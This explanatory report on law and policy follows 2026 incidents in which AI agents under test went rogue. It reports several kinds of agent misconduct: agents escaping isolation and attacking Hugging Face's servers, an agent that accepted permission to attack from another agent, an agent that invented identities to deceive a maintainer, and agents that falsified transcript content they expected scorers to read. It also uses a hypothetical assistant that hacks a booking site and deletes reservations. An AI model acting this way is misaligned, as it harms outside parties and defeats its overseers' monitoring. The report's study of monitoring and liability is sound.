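OpenAI held every role on its side, so it can blame no other company, except perhaps the maker of the shared software, which had unknown flaws. In the British case, the roles were split. Anthropic had trained the model and let AISI, a government body, switch off the filters. AISI ran the agent, chose its permissions and held the logs. The maintainer had not agreed to the test and could not have known that the new contributor was an agent being tested by the British government.

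### Why product rules may miss a test

Most of the rules in earlier sections apply when an agent reaches customers. China tests phone agents before the phone goes on sale, and Senator Warner's bill would require providers to register agents before the agents use a large platform. OpenAI's research model would not have gone through either step, because OpenAI did not plan to release it.

Mythos 5 is a less clear case because it was partly released. Anthropic already offered it by invitation, according to iTnews, but AISI's version, with the filters off, was not available commercially. Inspecting the product that customers receive would have revealed little about the agent that wrote to the maintainer.

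Regulating AI models when they are sold made sense when a model under test could do little except produce text for its testers. AISI admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. The danger now depends on what an agent can reach, and an agent being tested in a laboratory may have fewer safeguards than one on sale.

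Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model or system goes on the market or into service. The exemption is reasonable because developers have to test a system to find out whether it meets the Act's requirements, and they can't be expected to meet them all before the first test. Some lawyers argue that the exemption puts the July tests beyond the Act's reach, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

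The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, to collect data. OpenAI had planned a closed test, although its agents reached Hugging Face's servers. On the wording alone, the lawyers seem to be right about this. But their reading would oddly give a company that carefully planned a trial with real users more duties than one that lost control of its agents.

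The Commission has a stronger argument about GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. Article 55's duty to reduce systemic risk covers a model's development as well as its sale and use. If the duty applies to Sol, it is hard to dismiss the model's part in the attack as research on an unreleased product. To cover the internal model, which did most of the damage, the Commission would have to show that OpenAI's duties for the models it sells extend to an unreleased prototype.

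### What officials have done

By mid-October, the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, The Next Web reported. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, according to Reuters. Opening an investigation would not mean the Commission had found that either company broke the law. The Commission can already use its enforcement powers over model providers, so the dispute is likely to be about the exemption.

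Its interest in Anthropic seems to come from four separate incidents that Anthropic had found in tests built by another partner. The instructions stated that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Reports that merge these incidents with the British test misidentify the operator.

**California** sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The claim concerns how OpenAI ran its tests, so whether the model was for sale should not matter much. The alarm of 27 June will probably help the state, because OpenAI will find it difficult to call the attack unforeseeable after staff traced an earlier version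 of it. OpenAI can answer that the earlier activity stayed mostly inside its own network and that the July attack used previously unknown flaws. In early December the case was less than three weeks old.

**The Federal Trade Commission (FTC)** confirmed in mid-October that it had sent subpoenas to both companies, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The agency is relying on its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices. That power applies more readily to a company that promised customers more safety than it delivered than to the break-in itself, because the main victim of the break-in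 was another company. A subpoena is a demand for evidence, and the FTC has not accused either company of a violation. Anthropic has warned investors that the inquiry could be costly and could change how it designs its models.

**The UK Information Commissioner**, who enforces data protection law, has made enquiries and issued a call for evidence. The law applies when an organisation handles information about identifiable people, and it has no general exception for products not yet on sale. An agent that researches a project's maintainers and writes to them almost certainly handles such information. A call for evidence can lead to guidance or to nothing, so it is too early to treat it as enforcement.

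Criminal law has played little part so far. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were responsible. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Intent is the main obstacle to a prosecution. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, pointed out in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that hacking law requires someone to break in knowingly. Nobody at OpenAI had sent an agent to Hugging Face, whereas in Amazon's case against Perplexity, the appeals court could treat the agent as a tool because a customer had sent it shopping.

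### How the companies replied

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that it should never have happened. It stopped all work on the research model, paused some training and now requires automated monitoring of agents' reasoning in tests of its more capable models. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alarm is false. Delangue wanted more, and asked OpenAI for "radical transparency", including the details of the hack, and for $100 million of computing power to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

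Anthropic's first statement on the British test focused more on testing than on its model. The company told Axios that the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). By October it had examined the records and called the agent's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The second response is more convincing because open internet access let the agent reach a maintainer but doesn't explain why it invented people to deceive one.

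AISI accepted that its own choices had partly enabled the behaviour. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters had attacked real targets. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defended the experiment as "good science and reasonable practice" but thought that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

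### What might have stopped the attacks

Narrower permissions would very probably have prevented the worst of the British incident. AISI gave agents internet access so they could download tools. An agent that could download files but not open accounts, post or send messages could not have pressed anyone to accept its code. It might have looked for a way around the limit, but no agent in that test tried to break out of its sandbox. AISI used finer network controls in all its other evaluations and is now adding them to this kind of test.

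The Hugging Face case shows how much a permission depends on the software that enforces it. OpenAI had denied its agents direct internet access, but they reached the internet anyway. It had also given many of them the same login for the shared service, whereas Singapore's IMDA recommends separate identities. OpenAI withdrew that login from new work on 5 and 6 July. By 8 July the agents had found another way to exchange messages, so separate logins alone would probably not have stopped them from communicating. OpenAI removed the shared service after the attack. Doing so earlier would have closed the route the agents used.

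Agent identifiers would have helped mostly after the attacks. On 16 July, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not who operated the agent. A reliable identifier on the traffic would have let it call OpenAI that day, or several days earlier if it had seen the identifier during the attack. But these agents used other people's logins, and the one in the British test invented identities and hid where its traffic came from. An identity code works for agents whose operators keep it attached, and here the operators had lost control of how their agents identified themselves.

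The case of the agent that waited for "GO" is a better argument for checking authority. The agent had noticed that nobody had allowed it to attack Hugging Face, but then accepted permission from another agent that had no authority to give it. An external system that required a signed delegation from a human would have rejected the message.

OpenAI kept logs, and investigators used more than a thousand of them to reconstruct the attack, but nobody was reading them at the time. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but it favors the company because OpenAI made it afterwards, about an attack it had already studied. It also leaves out how many false alarms the system would raise. Detection also helps only if staff act on it, and after the June alarm they identified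 the activity and let it continue.

Logs are less dependable than they look. Wijk and colleagues found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts they examined, agents had falsified small parts because they expected the scorer to read them. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that a model's bad excuses can mislead whoever monitors it. A reviewer who reads that the maintainer is "simulated" may conclude that nothing is wrong. Operators should therefore also keep a record of network traffic where agents can't alter it. In the British test, the misconduct was detected from network traffic rather than the agent's reasoning, but by then it had been going on for up to three days.

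Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, sees a lack of monitoring as the failure common to all these cases. "You just don't test without monitoring," he told Scientific American. The two tests had opposite rules on internet access and both went wrong, so the evidence supports his view better than it supports any single technical fix.

Better tasks would also have reduced the misbehavior, but not eliminated it. OpenAI's agents kept working for days on problems that may have had no answer, and in some of AISI's runs a mistake in the instructions made the intended solution look impossible. But some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

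### Who checks the testers

Outside supervision is the hardest of these safeguards to judge, because no outsider supervised either test. After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, US Representative Greg Casar called for regular mandatory independent testing and mandatory disclosure of security incidents, The National (2026) reported. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, according to The Decoder.

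METR's investigation shows what an invited outsider can do. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and saw over a thousand unredacted transcripts. They took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. Some of their findings embarrassed the company. But OpenAI chose the period and the questions and could remove confidential details, and the review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation. The review therefore explains the agents' conduct much better than it explains why staff let the test continue in June. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that, while editing the report, they considered whether it might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

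A duty to report near misses might have made more difference than an investigation afterwards. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, more than six weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. If OpenAI had been required to report this, a regulator with no interest in finishing the test might have asked why agents that were meant to be isolated could talk to one another. The regulator might also have left the report unread. The EU Act's duty to report serious incidents would not have applied, because these agents were not high-risk systems and the first escapes harmed nobody.

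The British case is a problem for proposals that governments do the supervising. AISI is the kind of expert public body such proposals rely on, yet it ran its agents without monitoring designed for the test. It did stop them within an hour of the alarm, notify GitHub and publish an account of its mistakes within about a week. It also planned an independent review by METR, but in August the two were still deciding what the review would cover. A law requiring outside supervision of dangerous tests would need to include tests the government runs itself.

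## Who is liable when an agent causes harm

A fine for careless testing punishes the company but does not compensate the people it harmed, who usually have to rely on liability law to recover their losses. After the July attacks, Stan (2026) concluded in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that the law has no clear answer. Herbosch (2025) had found in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI largely fits traditional doctrine. Traditional doctrines do apply to agents, but they often exclude the kind of loss an agent causes or require evidence that the victim doesn't have.

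The trip to Lisbon could lead to two kinds of loss. In the first, the travel agency's assistant buys a £164 ticket for 5 December instead of 12 May. In the second, the traveller also wants a room at a small guesthouse that is full. The assistant finds a flaw in the guesthouse's booking site and deletes 60 reservations to free a room, which costs the owner €6,000. The traveller has a contract with the travel agency, but the guesthouse has no contract with anyone behind the assistant.

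### Whether the traveller has to pay the airline

Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Under section 14, software acting as an "electronic agent" can form a contract even if no human knew of or reviewed what it did. An airline could therefore treat a ticket ordered by an AI agent as sold.

Section 10 of the same act lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with someone else's software, if the software gave them no chance to correct the error. The traveller probably couldn't use this rule against the airline, because the assistant filled in the airline's form. The traveller might be able to use it against the travel agency, having typed "12/5" into the agency's software and never seen a confirmation screen.

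The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, in *Agentic AI Part II*, expects such disputes to depend on how much authority the consumer gave the agent, whether the set-up led others to rely on it, and what confirmations the agent asked for. It also questions whether consumers have notice of terms that an agent accepts for them. If the assistant ticked the box that made the fare non-refundable, the traveller may never have had notice of that condition.

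In China, the Hangzhou Internet Court held that a chatbot's promise did not bind the company behind it, because an AI is not a legal person and cannot declare an intention (Zhejiang Fazhi Bao, 2026). In June 2025, the chatbot had given a user named Liang information about a university campus that did not exist. When Liang objected, it repeated the claim and offered 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. It acknowledged the error after Liang showed it the university's website, and Liang sued for 9,999 yuan. The ruling concerned an offer that nobody had asked the chatbot to make. A court could still enforce a purchase that a user had requested, by treating the agent as the user's means of ordering.

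If the ticket is valid, the traveller has to pay the airline and recover the money from the travel agency. In Britain, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires businesses to provide services with reasonable care and skill, and they can't exclude that duty in their terms. A claim under this Act is probably the traveller's best, and it doesn't require any new law on AI.

### Fault: who should have been more careful

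Under fault-based liability, the claimant must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss. One way to judge reasonable care is to compare the cost of a precaution with the losses it would prevent. Suppose the assistant makes 20,000 bookings a year and misreads one date in 500, producing 40 wrong tickets and costing customers £6,560. A confirmation screen that caught three quarters of these errors would save customers £4,920 a year, so an agency that refused to spend £1,000 a year on one would look careless.

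In negligence cases, however, English and American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses when the parties have no contract, so the traveller would have trouble suing the AI company for the price of a ticket. The guesthouse may face the same objection, unless the court treats the deleted reservations as damaged property.

The guesthouse would also have to show who was careless. It could blame the AI company for a model that exploits security flaws, the software firm for letting the assistant change data on other people's sites, or the travel agency for launching the assistant without enough testing. *AI Agents & Liability*, a position paper on tort law, reduces this to who is best able to prevent the harm and what counts as reasonable care. It proposes using technical research to establish which harms a developer should foresee. Past incidents also help establish this.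 After an agent cancelled a stranger's gym reservation in August 2026, a company would struggle to argue that the deletion of guesthouse reservations was unforeseeable.

interface, a European think tank, points out that it may still be difficult to prove that anyone could have prevented a particular harm, because an agent's decisions are hard to predict.

### Defects: when care is no excuse

Strict product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. The claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

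Product liability is little help with the wrong ticket, because it mainly covers injuries and damage to other property, and the traveller has lost only money. The guesthouse has a better argument that the product was defective, since nobody expects a booking assistant to attack a hotel's website. But it would have to show that software counts as a product, which American courts have disagreed about, and that lost business data count as damage.

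It may also be unclear which product was defective. The same model can behave much better in one harness than in another, so the AI company could argue that its model was safe until the software firm connected it to the wrong tools.

### Employers: paying for someone else's mistake

An employer is usually liable for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of work, however carefully the employer chose and supervised that person. If a human clerk at the travel agency had misread the date, the agency would have been liable no matter how well it had trained the clerk. If the same rule applied to AI agents, victims would not have to work out which company had made the technical mistake.

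The analogy has two problems. First, the rule depends on an employee having done something wrong, and software can't be negligent in law, so a court would have to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have been at fault. Second, employers can argue that an employee acted outside the job, as a clerk who hacked a guesthouse arguably did, but such defences may not carry over to AI agents, according to a DLA Piper warning that AI Standard of Care's *Agentic AI Liability*, an anonymous online guide, cites. That seems fair, since an agent acts only because a company set it to work.

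In a 2024 ruling in *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about hiring software, the court allowed the claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent to go forward. It did not decide whether Workday had discriminated against anyone. The same guide overstates this ruling when it presents the case as establishing that AI vendors can be directly liable for discrimination.

### Four instruments, two of them binding

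China, California, the EU and members of the US Congress have each adjusted these doctrines or proposed to.

| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese Supreme People's Court opinion | Guidance to courts since 7 September | Makes fault the general rule |
| California's AB 316 | In force since 1 January | Removes one defence |
| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products put on the market after 9 December | Treats software as a product and makes proof easier |
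| US SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft of 2 December | Would make developers liable to third parties |

### China makes fault the general rule

The Chinese opinion has 24 articles and draws on existing laws such as the Civil Code, according to MLex's *China top court issues first AI dispute guidelines, leaves copyright questions open* (2026). It creates no new law, but lower courts take such documents seriously. Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, explains that ordinary fault liability under Article 1165(1) of the Civil Code is now the default for harm involving AI, so the claimant generally has to prove fault unless another law provides otherwise. The court wanted to avoid discouraging innovation while the industry is young.

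In judging fault, courts should consider the system's autonomy and transparency, its potential risks, the steps taken to prevent harm, and how far each party could foresee and control the risk. Zhao reports no rule that greater autonomy raises the duty of care for developers and providers. A judge might expect more safeguards from a company that lets an agent act alone, or might accept that the company could not have foreseen what the agent would do. The first approach makes more sense, because otherwise a company could reduce its liability by supervising its product less.

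The opinion also adopts a "safe harbour" from internet law, under which a provider can avoid paying compensation if it promptly removes infringing content after a complaint. *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance* (Lv, 2026) quotes Si Yanli, a court official, as saying that providers can't foresee what users will type or review every result. Users who deliberately induce harmful output can also be liable, according to Newsgd's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes*. Removing content after a complaint works for a defamatory article, which does more damage the longer it stays online, but it would not help the guesthouse, because its reservations were gone before anyone could complain.

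The court is more helpful to claimants on evidence. Zhao describes how a developer that denies copyright infringement may have to produce records of its training data and how the model operates. A similar order to produce an agent's logs would help the guesthouse at least as much, since it has no other way to see what the assistant did.

The opinion covers self-driving car accidents caused by both a vehicle defect and the driver's fault, according to Internet Info Agency's *Supreme Court Issues First Judicial Rules on AI* (2026). Agents will produce many similar cases, such as when a user gives an ambiguous date and the model doesn't ask about it.

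### California removes one excuse

AB 316 added a section to California's Civil Code that bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) describes the law as a simple guardrail that will last as the technology changes.

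After a chatbot on Air Canada's website misinformed a passenger about fares, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay the passenger.

The section doesn't make anyone liable by itself. A claimant still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other basis for a claim. Defendants keep their other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A September 2025 amendment clarified this, according to the California Legislature's analysis. The travel agency could therefore point to the ambiguous date, or to a hidden instruction that an attacker planted on a web page.

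The foreseeability defence may allow AI companies to make part of the forbidden argument anyway. A company can't tell a jury that the assistant deleted the reservations by itself, but it can apparently still argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen the deletion, which is close to the same argument. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right. The prohibition is useful mainly because it lets courts focus directly on what the humans knew and did.

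### The EU covers software, but not every loss

The revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product, including software that runs in the cloud. Both the firm that sells an agent and the company that supplies a defective model for it can be liable. A company can still be liable for a defect that arose after the sale if the defect came from an update under the company's control. This matters for agents because their operators often replace the model.

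The directive looks as if it were made for cases like the guesthouse's, but it covers neither of the two losses. Only natural persons can claim under it, and only for:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless they use it exclusively for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data that they don't use for professional purposes

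The ticket is a purely financial loss, and the reservations are business data. A traveller in London would have to claim under British law anyway. If the assistant had deleted a French customer's family photos while saving a boarding pass, the customer could claim the cost of recovering them.

Where the directive does apply, it makes claims much easier to prove. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

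Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity is exempt. The exemption protects volunteers who contribute to a harness like OpenClaw, but not a company that builds a commercial product on it.

A second directive, on AI liability, would have made fault-based claims easier as well, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the resulting gaps and the renewed calls for legislation. For now, the guesthouse would have to prove fault under national law without the directive's presumptions.

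### A draft that would protect outsiders

The SAFE AI Act would help the guesthouse most. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Three members of the House of Representatives published an outline on 19 November and the draft text on 2 December. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the proposal as a set of minimum standards that would leave states free to adopt stronger protections. Most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after Congress passed it, and so far only one Republican supports it.

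The guesthouse is clearly a third party. The traveller is the agent's user, so the wrong ticket would probably remain a matter for contract law. The word "unintended" could be harder to apply. If the travel agency had told the assistant to get a room "by any means", the AI company would say that the agency had intended something like the deletion. The clause will work best if a deletion counts as unintended unless somebody asked for it.

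A rival proposal, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, would also make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

### Should the model provider pay?

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) identifies two disputes that people often mix together. One is whether companies should pay for all harm their agents cause or only when they took too few precautions. The other is how to divide responsibility among the model maker, the cloud provider, the company that deployed the agent and its user.

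Liability currently tends to fall on the deployer. The usual reason, according to the anonymous reference site Agent Liability, is that the deployer chose the agent and put it in front of customers, while the model provider normally has no direct legal link to those customers. Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, published in Just Security, that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) calls for three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

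One argument for making the provider pay is that it is better able to prevent the harm. A travel agency can't retrain a model that tends to exploit security flaws, and may not be able to detect the tendency. The provider can test for it once and fix it for every customer. The provider is also more likely to have the money to compensate victims. If a ten-person agency caused €5 million of damage, it would go bankrupt and the victims would get very little.

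The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group focused on the risks of advanced AI, has drafted two model bills for US states based on this reasoning. The first treats the developer of a frontier model as its manufacturer, unless someone else has altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. Distributors and deployers can also be liable, according to their contribution. Under the second, which covers only catastrophic harm, victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect, and deployers and users would be exempt. A developer that publishes its model's weights, so that anyone can run the model, would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes.

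The main objection to holding the AI provider liable is that the provider doesn't control what the agent is used for or what it can access. The travel agency decided to sell non-refundable tickets without a confirmation screen, and the software firm decided what the assistant could do on other websites. With an open model, the provider may not know the agency exists. If the provider paid for every wrong ticket, the agency would have no reason to add the screen. The provider would probably raise its prices for everyone, including careful agencies. Providers might also refuse customers in risky fields or demand to inspect their systems.

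A different objection, from Ramakrishnan in the Yale Journal on Regulation, is that liability may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, although society depends on them to discover those risks. A company's own warnings can become evidence against it, as may happen to OpenAI in California's lawsuit. This worry is strongest under a fault rule, where what the company knew is central to the case. Under strict liability, the company would pay whether or not it had looked for risks, so it would have more reason to look. Ramakrishnan still calls for government or independent experts to check developers' work in advance.

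Other legislators would shield developers on certain conditions. Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would protect developers that publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, provided they did not cause critical harm intentionally or recklessly. According to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*, the federal RISE Act of 2025 would require developers to publish information including a model's known failures and the instructions that shape its behaviour, and doctors and lawyers would remain responsible for how they use the model. A professional can check a draft contract before signing it, but the guesthouse had no chance to check anything, so shielding the developer is much harder to justify when the victim is an outsider.

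The travel agency should pay first for the ticket, because it could have prevented the mistake cheaply and has a contract with the customer. Joint and several liability suits the loss from the reservations, because both the AI company and the software firm had a realistic chance to prevent the attack, and the guesthouse has no way of knowing which of them failed. Suppose a court assigned 50% of the €6,000 to the AI company, 30% to the software firm and 20% to the agency. The guesthouse could collect the whole sum from any of them, and that company would then recover the others' shares. If the software firm went bankrupt, the other two companies would bear its €1,800 instead of the guesthouse.

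The drawback is that a rich company with a small share of the responsibility may end up paying the others' shares too. A legislature could limit this by exempting companies whose share is very small, though victims would then carry more of the risk.

### Contracts that move the loss

The AI company and the travel agency may already have agreed to divide liability differently from how a court would. The AI company's terms might limit its liability to the fees the agency paid in the past year, say £3,000, and require the agency to cover any claims by outsiders. The guesthouse never accepted these terms, so it could still sue the AI company. But the AI company could then make the travel agency cover the claim, even though the agency had no means of fixing the model.

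Small customers have little power to negotiate such terms, so several proposals would restrict the terms themselves. The Future of Life Institute's bills would void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto others. The AI LEAD Act, a US bill, would make terms in developers' contracts with deployers unenforceable if they unreasonably limit the developer's liability, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. In return, a deployer might be held liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The EU directive doesn't allow companies to exclude or limit their liability to injured people by contract.

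A complete ban on contracts that shift losses would go too far. If a software firm promises an AI company that its harness will block changes to other people's websites, the firm should be able to agree to pay for the consequences if the harness fails to block them. The case for a ban is stronger for clauses that make a customer pay for faults only the provider could have fixed.

### Proving a case without logs

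The guesthouse can see that 60 reservations have disappeared, but to win a case based on fault, it needs to know whose agent deleted them, what instructions and tools the agent had, and whether anyone had approved the deletion. The companies hold nearly all of this information, if they recorded it.

Srinivasan (2026), in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, argues that policymakers should require traceability before harm occurs and courts have to improvise. California's AB 316 and the EU AI Act assume a fairly simple chain of developer, deployer and user. But if the travel agency's assistant uses a hotel-booking agent, which uses a third agent to search for rooms, the assistant's logs may show only that it requested a room.

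Disclosure orders, such as those under the EU directive, work only if a record exists. A company that keeps poor records could therefore be better off than one that keeps good ones, because the person suing it would have less evidence. Courts could remove this advantage by presuming that an agent caused the harm if the company running it failed to keep reasonable logs. The company would then have to prove otherwise, which would have been easy with logs. The rule should exempt people who run an agent at home, since few of them would know what to keep.

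### Insurance

Liability insurance can compensate victims when the defendant can't pay, and a small company may prefer a fixed premium to the risk of ruin. Insurers can also encourage precautions, for example by offering the travel agency a lower premium if it asks customers to confirm every payment and keeps its logs for two years.

Agents are hard to insure because many may fail at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 travel agencies, each with a 1% chance of causing a €100,000 loss each year. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about €1 million a year on average and very rarely more than €2 million. If all the agencies use the same model and one flaw in it causes all the losses, the average is still €1 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and €100 million in the other. Few insurers could bear that without high premiums, a limit on the total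 payout or help from reinsurers, which insure insurers.

Road traffic law could be a model for protecting outsiders. interface compares agents to self-driving cars under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which moves responsibility from the person in the car towards the companies behind the technology. Under an earlier British law, from 2018, the insurer of a car that was driving itself must compensate the victim first and can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible.

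With a similar rule for commercial agents, the guesthouse could recover its €6,000 without proving whether the model or the harness was at fault. The insurer, which has more lawyers and engineers, would argue over fault with the AI company and the software firm. But the guesthouse would still need to know whose agent it was. Cars are easier to trace because they carry number plates and drivers who cause accidents usually have to stop. Until agents are as easy to identify, the scheme would also need a fund for victims of unknown agents, like Britain's fund for people hit by untraced drivers.
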